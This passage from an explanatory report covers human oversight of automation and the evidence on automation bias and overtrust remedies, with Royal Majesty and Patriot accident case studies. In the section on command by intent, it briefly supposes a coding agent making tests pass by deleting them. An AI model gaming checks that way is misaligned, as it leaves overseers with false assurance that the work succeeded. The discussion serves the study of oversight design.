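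However, the figure of −0.90 is much less reliable than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured how people performed after a failure, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of them, Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, also worked on the meta-analysis. Keeping people involved in decisions is reasonable advice, but in 2014 the evidence for setting the boundary at exactly that point came from one research group.

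### Nuclear crews

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) instead tested licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews worked through test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of automation. During the test a pressure relief valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant later brought the relief system into use, and the crew had to close a second valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

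The crews did not handle the stuck valve significantly worse with more automation, and their workload did not fall. Their situation awareness rose, although the theory had predicted it would fall. Jamieson and Skraaning had already lost patience with the theory. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) presented "four studies on the road to disillusionment", and in another paper from the same period they described frameworks based on levels as suffering a "crisis of confidence".

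Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the failure was in a plant valve, not in the procedure software, which worked as its designers intended. An aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the stuck valve did stop the software from going on to its next step. They developed the point in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), using three aviation events to argue that researchers define automation failure too narrowly.

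Jamieson and Skraaning are right that operators have to deal with both software that stops and software that recommends a wrong step. But only the first failure gives the crew a clue that something is wrong. Their experiment is informative about that kind of failure but provides little evidence about the second.

The dispute over awareness is easier to settle. After each scenario, crews rated how important various readings had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that no measure of awareness is well validated for process control, and that pausing a realistic simulation to ask questions would disrupt it. Those are good reasons to have used their questionnaire, but ratings of importance are still not evidence that crews knew the state of the plant.

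Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews were enough to reveal a difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument on this point. They added data from two more scenarios, which by their calculation gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, and still found none. But they did not measure routine performance, so half of the predicted trade-off went untested. The crews reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that this may reflect unfamiliarity or dislike, while Wickens and colleagues think these reports deserved more weight.

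The lumberjack effect therefore has decent support among students doing fairly simple tasks, but its size among trained professionals is unknown, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open for real workplaces. Nuclear crews have colleagues, written procedures and years of training, any of which could protect them from the effect. A driver in a hands-free car has none of these, and may have more in common with the students. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings on drivers as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more with the automation on, and others did not.

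### When automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argue that automation changes what people do and makes them adapt their skills and routines. They reject the assumption behind lists like Fitts's, that work divides into separate tasks and a machine can take over one without changing the others. In their view, counting who does which task misses the main effects of automation, and they would rather ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

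Giving a machine part of a job also changes the work left to the person. When a programmer uses a coding agent, the agent does the typing and she still designs and reviews. She used to come to understand the code by writing it. Now she has to understand code she didn't write, which is a different and often harder task, and she also has to decide how to instruct the agent. A driver using BlueCruise has new work too, such as noticing which icon is lit and remembering what it means, which no driver had to do in 1990. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, reach a similar conclusion about ships' bridges from the grounding of the Royal Majesty.

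Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had caricatured their model. They pointed to many experiments that had measured workload, awareness and complacency, which designers using the model are meant to consider. Their defence is fair, because the 2000 model does not assume that the person's remaining work stays the same, and the question of how people and machines get along gives a designer little to calculate with. Dekker and Woods's objection applies more strongly to Fitts's list, and to any company that expects to save exactly the hours that a machine takes over.

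*Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) is about automation that can't detect when its model of the world is wrong. Such a machine may do the right thing for a situation that doesn't exist. Ford's rule about stationary vehicles is an example, because not braking is correct if the radar has picked up an overpass but disastrous if it has picked up a parked car. *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) adds that the consequences grow with the machine's capabilities, because people delegate more authority to more capable software.

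### Changing the division while the system runs

*What to Automate* (2013) attributes many of automation's bad effects to designers fixing its type and level in advance. The alternative is dynamic allocation, in which tasks move between person and machine during operation. Nielsen expected this to become normal. For example, a computer might take over a pilot's radio calls during a difficult approach and return them once she has time. In principle, this protects her from overload without leaving her idle for hours.

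Each handover between machine and person takes time. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 in the longer. Even after taking the wheel, a driver may need more time to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing.

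Much automation also hands work back to people when conditions get difficult, because it can't manage those conditions, whereas a helpful colleague would take on more work. The person then receives an extra task when she has the least attention to spare. Gillespie sees a further problem when a learning system allocates the work. The person in charge no longer chooses which subsystem does what, and may be unable to predict it, yet she remains responsible for the result.

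A safe mode makes a takeover less urgent because the machine can do something harmless if nobody takes over. The United Nations regulation for cars that let drivers stop watching in certain traffic requires the car to keep driving for at least ten seconds after it requests a takeover. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car slows to a stop. The stop is essential because ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers.

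A safe mode's effectiveness depends on whether the system has a safe state to enter. A train can usually stop safely, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway creates a new danger, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A coding agent that stops halfway through editing a file does little harm, because the programmer can restore the old version. If it stops halfway through moving a company's customer records to a new database, the records may end up in a worse state than if it had finished the job badly.

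Under command by intent, the operator sets a goal and the machine chooses how to reach it, which reduces handovers between them. Military officers can command this way because their subordinates share years of training and know what an order leaves out. But a coding agent told to make the tests pass could do so by deleting them, so the operator has to state limits as well as a goal.

Gillespie describes a way to divide work called authorised power, in which each part of a system may take a defined range of actions on its own and must refer anything else upwards. A part that finds no safe action goes into a fail-safe mode and informs the other parts. For example, an agent might be free to edit files in one project but have to ask before it deletes data or spends money. The designer still has to choose the limits. If they are too tight, the agent asks so often that the user stops reading the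 requests. Limits that are too loose let it take most of the actions that matter without asking.

### The final say

When a machine's mistakes could be serious, many people think a human should always make the final decision. The best-known example supporting this view is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged it a false alarm. *Human Says No* recounts that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as a launch.

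Petrov had the authority to disagree with the warning system, a few minutes to think, and reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellite. The system showed only a handful of missiles, when a real first strike would have involved far more, and ground radar had not confirmed them. An operator whose only information comes from the machine she is checking lacks such reasons.

Many operators also lack the time to check a machine's decisions. The Straits Times points out that military AI systems can greatly increase the number of potential targets while shrinking the time between finding a target and striking it to minutes or seconds. The same column mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Suppose five such colleagues each produce 20 changes a day with an agent's help, and a careful review takes 15 minutes.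 A senior engineer would need 25 hours a day to review them all, so she would have to skim or the company would have to slow the agents down.

Even with enough time, an operator may defer to the machine. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, told the National Academy of Engineering forum that overriding a machine and being wrong is "a huge risk". Operators will approve the machine's decisions if they expect punishment for wrong overrides but not for wrong approvals. An operator may also override the machine when it is right. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, when the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person made the results worse on average.

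When a complex system fails, its human operator can take the blame even though they may have had little real control over what happened. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

Operators are sometimes at fault, as when a driver watches a film in a car that needs supervision. But a rule that a human must have the final say can settle who takes the blame without making failure less likely. In the example of the improved machine, the operator prevented 30 failures in every million tasks and could be blamed for the other 70.

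Some philosophers reject the rule. Nathan Wood argues that armed forces can permissibly use even weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time. People can still exercise control beforehand, by deciding where and for how long a weapon operates and what it may attack. Control beforehand is more realistic than approving each decision when events move too fast for anyone to follow, but it works only as well as people can predict the circumstances. Human approval of each decision makes most sense where a person has enough time, has information that the machine lacks and can refuse without being punished.

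### Oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of AI systems classified as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. The article specifically requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

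Article 14 mostly requires that a human be able to intervene, rather than approve each decision. This is closer to level 7 than to level 5. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exemptions from this rule for police and border authorities.

Requiring two people to confirm a match helps less than it might seem to, because both look at the same two photographs and know that the system has declared a match. A false match that convinces one of them will probably convince the other. When each person misses 30 percent of false matches, independent judgments would leave both missing only 9 percent, but the true figure could be much closer to 30.

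These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July and postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

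Article 14 probably does not apply directly to either of the two systems classified earlier, because cars have their own approval rules and an ordinary coding agent is not a high-risk system under the Act. For the systems it does cover, the article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A provider could supply clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button without knowing whether the overseer would notice three in ten failures or nine in ten.

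## Experiments on ways to correct misplaced trust

The EU's AI Act calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, and the simplest way to make them aware is to warn them. But a warning can make their decisions less accurate. Carla, one of the three imaginary doctors, accepted all 100 of her diagnostic aid's yes-or-no answers, 80 of which were right. Suppose a warning leads her to overrule a quarter of the answers, more or less at random. She would then reject 5 of the 20 wrong answers but also 20 of the 80 right ones, leaving her with 65 correct diagnoses instead of 80.

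Carla trusts the aid less, but she is no better at discrimination (telling right outputs from wrong ones). Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*. Curing overtrust means stopping people from relying on a machine when, and only when, relying on it would be wrong, whereas many remedies just raise or lower trust.

### Explanations

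*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea that people who can see a machine's reasons will notice when those reasons are bad. In its studies, 1,626 online workers either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. Most of them saw an AI system's suggested answer and its confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could get the best score by always agreeing with it.

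On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's suggestions and confidence reached 89 percent, and those who also saw explanations of its answers reached 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its answers either way. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes.

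Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive version that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not improve. One reason may be that the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 beer reviews it was least sure about, so people who doubted it indiscriminately would usually be doubting a correct answer.

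Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that explanations often fail because checking them is as much work as doing the task. They asked people which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

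In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes (50 squares by 50), people accepted fewer wrong exits when they saw the route. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but checking whether a line crosses a wall is fairly quick. When the researchers wrote the route out instead ("left, up, right"), it did not help. When they coloured the line blue from the point where it broke through a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, though only 15 people saw this version.

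Drawing the route also raised accuracy across all the large mazes, which is good evidence that people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones and were not just rejecting more of them. In a separate experiment, participants accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers likewise did better when they received payment and feedback.

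The checking formula can account for both sets of results. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile until the machine was right 99.375 percent of the time. Drawing the route makes checking easier. If that lowers the cost of a check from 5 to 1, checking is worthwhile up to 99.875 percent. Highlighting words in a beer review saves little effort, because a careful reader still has to read the review. It may also make the check less effective by drawing attention to evidence for the AI's answer. If a check that costs 5 catches only 40 percent of errors instead of 80, it is worthwhile only up to 98.75 percent.

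A route through a maze also comes close to proving the answer, since an exit must be right if the route reaches it without crossing a wall. Few explanations offer that much proof. A highlighted patch on a scan shows where the software found something suspicious, but the radiologist still has to decide whether it is a tumour. The simulated AI's explanations also exposed every mistake it made, whereas a real system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

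Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Vera Liao and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast with a language model in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In an experiment with 308 people, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent. Sources let a reader check an answer against something outside the model, although opening them takes time.

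### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure can show people which answers to check, but only if it is lower for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases and displays "80 percent" beside every answer. The figure is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a user find the 20 wrong answers. Now suppose the aid displays "95 percent" beside 70 answers and "45 percent" beside the other 30, and both figures are accurate. About 16 or 17 of the 20 errors will be among those 30, so a user with little time can check those first.

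John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) tested confidence displays on 30 instructor pilots in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. The pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the rest also saw updates on its confidence during the flight. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The overall reliability figure could not have helped in this way because it was the same on every approach.

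Knowing that a machine's confidence is low doesn't always help a person find the right answer. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. People relied on the AI more selectively when they saw its confidence, but their final predictions were no more accurate. People who have no information beyond what the machine has may do no better than it does on the hard cases. Bansal's experiments can't show how much displaying confidence helped, because everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw its confidence.

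The confidence an AI displays may be wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy*, Jingshu Li and colleagues (2024) found experimentally that overconfident AI led people to rely on it too much, and underconfident AI too little. Most people found it hard to tell that the figures were off. Telling participants how well calibrated the AI was helped them notice the problem, but it also lowered their trust, much as the warning did for Carla, and they then relied on the AI too little. Their decisions were no better overall.

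People may detect a false claim about a machine's overall reliability more easily than false confidence figures for individual answers. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 studies of attempts to calibrate trust, including one in which people quickly disregarded a false reliability figure and went by what they saw. If a machine is said to be right 90 percent of the time but is right only 60 percent of the time, a user who learns the outcomes will see about four errors in ten cases instead of one. If the figure varies from answer to answer, she has to keep a separate count for each figure, such as one for all the answers marked "90 percent."

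Language models often express confidence through their wording, which may have little to do with how likely they are to be right. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for example, sounded confident whether it was right or wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people too confident in a model's answers. They also tested explanations that expressed different degrees of uncertainty. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people estimated its accuracy better and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The result is promising, but it came from questions with short answers, where researchers can calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer. They have no equally simple measure of confidence for longer work, such as an agent spending an hour rewriting a program.

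In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own judgments moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. The effect could persist after they stopped working with the AI, though immediate feedback on their answers weakened it. Operators compare a machine with themselves when they decide whether to rely on it, so a display of badly calibrated confidence could distort their view of both.

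### Making people think first

People who see a machine's answer first may just look for reasons to agree with it. If they have to form their own view beforehand, they can compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this idea with 199 online workers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals.

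Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The "cognitive forcing" designs made them do one of three things: decide before seeing the suggestion and then revise their answer if they wished, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These were the average results for finding the right ingredient:

| | No AI | AI suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
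|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's success rate on meals where the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. Across all meals, cognitive forcing made no significant difference.

The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing lowered success on the other three-quarters, where the AI was right, from about 72 to 67 percent, though this is only a rough estimate. If forcing raises success by 19 points when the machine is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the machine is right, it helps overall only when the machine is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With a machine that is wrong once in 20 cases, forcing people to think first would lower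 their overall success by almost 4 points. On these figures, forcing did improve discrimination somewhat, because it helped far more on wrong suggestions than it hurt on right ones, but a highly accurate machine leaves few errors for it to correct.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, and their main results combine all three. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting or clicking a button.

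The forcing designs modestly reduced user satisfaction. Participants rated them as more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were less keen to use them often, but neither difference was significant. People who trusted and liked the AI more did worse when it was wrong. This could mean that people dislike designs that make them think, or simply that people who like an AI accept more of its mistakes.

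People who enjoy effortful thinking may also gain more from being made to do it. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing people to think significantly helped only this group when the AI was wrong. But both groups improved at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence that one group benefits more is mixed.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested deciding first as the only intervention, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Deciding first seems to have lowered their reliance on the AI without helping them tell when it was right. They may have become reluctant to change an answer once they had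 committed to it.

### Being told about failures and experiencing them

In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) compared training that only tells people a machine can fail with training that also lets them see it fail. They trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All the trainees learned that the aid could be wrong, but only half experienced some wrong diagnoses during training.

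Later, trainees who had experienced failures looked at more of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, but they could still be complacent. The people who followed a false diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least.

More checking is a better result than lower trust, because an operator who checks a correct diagnosis will usually accept it, losing some time but keeping the benefit of the aid. The experiment therefore found a change in the behaviour that lets operators tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, but with 24 participants it was too small to show much about how many accidents such training would prevent. Trainers can also stage only the kinds of failure they have thought of, a limit Bainbridge saw in simulators.

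In 2019, researchers at Ulm University studied how advance knowledge of failures affects drivers' trust. They put 47 people in a simulator with a highly automated car. Half learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and experienced such a malfunction in a practice drive. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong. In the main drive, about half of each group experienced a malfunction, and the car then slowed and stopped at the side of the road.

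Among uninformed drivers who experienced the malfunction, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, then recovered to 5.55. Among informed drivers it barely changed, going from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83. Learning about the possible failure beforehand had not significantly lowered their trust either. So a manufacturer can describe its system's weaknesses without necessarily losing drivers' trust.

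But the researchers measured trust, not whether drivers could tell when the car was about to fail. Steady trust is reasonable if drivers expect an occasional harmless stop, but dangerous if they have learned to ignore malfunctions. The informed group also received a description and a practice malfunction, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Each of the four conditions had only about a dozen drivers. The drop in trust was statistically significant among the uninformed drivers but not among the informed ones, which doesn't by itself establish that the two groups differed.

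A specific description of a system can be enough to improve how people use it. Wischnewski and colleagues report that in a study by Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues, explaining an automated vehicle's abilities and limits reduced accidents with a less capable vehicle. It also raised trust in both that vehicle and a more capable one. Trust can rise while accidents fall if drivers know when to trust the car. General training in AI seems to offer weaker protection. The physicians in Qazi's trial had completed 20 hours of it and still did worse when their chatbot made mistakes.

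People may not retain what they have only read about. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems (2013) gave 51 drivers different descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control, then had them use it in a simulator three times over six weeks. Problems that the drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of the system. This was useful when the problem was fictitious, as some were. But a driver who reads once that her car may not brake for a stationary vehicle, and then goes a year without encountering one, could forget the warning in the same way. Drivers whose description left out real problems trusted the system less and less as they encountered them.

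### Prompts that respond to the user

Unlike training and warnings, which are the same for everyone, an adaptive prompt appears only when someone seems to be trusting a machine too much or too little. Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada (2020) tested such prompts in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Participants looked for potholes with an automated system whose accuracy varied. If they relied on it when its accuracy was low, or did the job themselves when it was high, a cue prompted them to reconsider. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, people who received these cues outperformed those who saw a continuous display of the system's performance.

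Because the cues worked in both directions, they could help people match their reliance to the conditions instead of just trusting the system less. But choosing the right cue requires information about how accurate the machine is at that moment. Experimenters can supply this in a simulation, whereas a real machine has to estimate it and can't detect the failures that Dekker and Woods call "wrong, strong and silent". During such a failure, the cue would not appear when the user needed it. The software might even cue a user who had rightly taken over to hand control back. And if the software can identify situations where the machine is unreliable, the machine could often be programmed not to act in them, instead of cueing the user.

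The software also has to estimate how much the user trusts the machine, usually from her behaviour alone, which is an imperfect measure of it.

A machine can also adapt its own behaviour. In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), Min Chen and colleagues programmed a robot to estimate how much its human partner trusted it while they cleared a table together. The robot could start with plastic bottles to build some trust before it reached for a wine glass. This improved the team's performance. Seeing the robot move some objects safely gave the partner better evidence than an apology or a friendly voice would have. But success with a plastic bottle is only weak evidence that a robot can handle a wine glass, so the method could also produce overtrust if the robot was clumsy with glass.

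### Apologies and other repairs

After a machine makes a mistake, designers may want it to win back the user's trust. Wischnewski and colleagues review experiments on how to do this, and the results conflict. In one, apologies worked better than denials. In another, explaining the error or promising to improve worked better than an apology alone. In two more, apologies had no effect. Expressing regret seemed to help in some cases. Taking the blame helped agents that seemed human, but machine-like agents did better when they blamed something else.

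In a study by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, apologies and similar messages raised people's opinion of a robot's benevolence and integrity but not of its ability. People were sensible not to think it more able, since an apology doesn't show whether the robot will make the same mistake again. Their higher opinion of its benevolence is harder to defend, because the programmers could have written the same apology for a careless robot.

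Trust repair therefore mostly raises trust. This helps when people have overreacted to a rare mistake and stopped using a good machine, as Dietvorst's participants did with the forecasting model, but it does harm if the fault remains. Telling users what caused the error, when it could recur and whether anyone has fixed it would be more useful than expressing regret, because they could then rely on the machine in some conditions and not others.

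Attempts to repair trust also become less effective with repetition. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had a robot make repeated mistakes and follow each with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. None of these fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, and denials were the least effective. If the robot keeps making mistakes, people are right not to regain full trust in it.

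### How long the effects last and who has been tested

Most of the evidence comes from short periods of use. The maze experiments typically took about 20 minutes, the meal experiment 15 and Bansal's review tasks 13. People may respond to an unfamiliar pop-up or a compulsory pause because it is new. After a month, a radiologist who must record an opinion before seeing the AI's may start entering anything just to reach the next screen, and a 15-minute experiment would not detect this.

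Beggiato and Krems ran their study for six weeks, which is unusually long, and found that some of what drivers had read at the start faded. In the Ulm experiment, the two groups that experienced the malfunction ended the drive with almost the same trust (5.96 for uninformed drivers, 5.90 for informed), so the benefit of advance information was already hard to see. Bahner's study shows that experiencing failures in training affects how people check a machine later in the experiment, but it doesn't show whether they still check it a year afterwards. Occasional refresher sessions with planted failures might maintain the effect, though researchers would have to test how often people need them.

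Few researchers have tested these remedies on people who do the relevant job. Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed 96 publications up to late 2022 and found 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies. Only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts. McGuirl and Sarter's study of instructor pilots and Fogliato's study of veterinary radiologists are valuable exceptions, though the pilots were in a simulator and the radiologists were reading X-rays for a study.

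## What accident investigations show

Unlike laboratory researchers, accident investigators can study people doing their real jobs, with lives at stake, using machines that had usually worked for a long time. They also recover details that nobody would have thought to ask about, such as how an officer had set an alarm. But they study only the voyages and drives that went wrong, and they know the outcome before they begin.

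### The Royal Majesty

At noon on 9 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston carrying 1,509 people. Its autopilot followed a programmed route using positions from a GPS receiver. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the GPS antenna came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. Wind and current gradually pushed the ship west, and the next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

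When the receiver switched to dead reckoning, it chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the officers' console. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them on this voyage. The installer had never connected the receiver to a louder external alarm.

The autopilot did not detect the switch either. Raytheon, which made the receiver, had designed it to mark its data as invalid in this situation. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed it to check for that mark, because its engineers expected a GPS receiver with no satellite signal to send blank data or a position that did not change. Each choice made some sense alone, but together they let the autopilot steer by bad data without warning.

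The officers had come to rely on another alarm, which sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning position. Earlier GPS trouble had usually set it off. This time the receiver was also using dead reckoning, with the same compass and speed data, so both positions were wrong by the same amount and the alarm did not sound. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plots could not reveal its error.

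The ship had an independent source of position, a radio navigation receiver called Loran-C, which was accurate near the American coast. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because the gap would have been about 14 miles by 5 pm if the ship had drifted steadily. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two.

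At about 7 pm the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marks the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck far to the west, and glare on the water kept him from identifying it by eye. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He took no action when lookouts reported red lights, which turned out to be on Nantucket, and then blue and white water straight ahead. A depth alarm might have warned him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting used to keep it quiet in harbour.

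The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, poor training by the cruise line, the design of the equipment and the second officer's failure to act on the signs that the ship was off course. The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, so the officers had good reason to trust it at the start of the voyage. The chief officer's mistake is fairly easy to understand, since he saw a buoy at about the right time and place. The second officer's mistake is harder to excuse, because he relied on the GPS to discount several signs that came from other sources. Watching his screen more closely would not have helped, because it showed the ship exactly on its route.

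### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. An operator must authorise each shot in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* describes how the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery's crew therefore believed they were the target, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the transponder had probably lost power while appearing normal to the aircrew. The battery's main communications equipment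 was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little outside information with which to question the computer's classification.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders responded to the first shootdown by keeping launchers on standby, so that somebody could take a second look before a missile was fired. Then radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so a ready launcher could fire, and one did. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and hit the F-18 instead.

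US and British investigators emphasised different causes of the Tornado's loss. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the RAF's inquiry had found several contributory factors, and that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft. According to FlightGlobal, the British investigators also cited the criteria Patriot used to classify targets, the rules for firing and the crews' training.

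A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board (2005), reviewed the whole campaign and found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews "were trained to trust the system's software". This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

Patriot's error rate can seem very low or very high, depending on whether it is measured per flight or per engagement. It shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 flights. But by Hawley's count it made only 11 engagements, and two of them were against friendly aircraft. A crew about to fire needs to know how likely it is that the target is hostile. As with alarms for rare faults, that likelihood can be low even when the system very rarely misclassifies anything.

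The Army was therefore mostly responsible for the crews' overtrust. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), some officers' skills in tracking other aircraft had atrophied because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he has a stake in the story, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it has not substantially lengthened their training, which Hawley considers too short for the job.

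### A test car in Tempe

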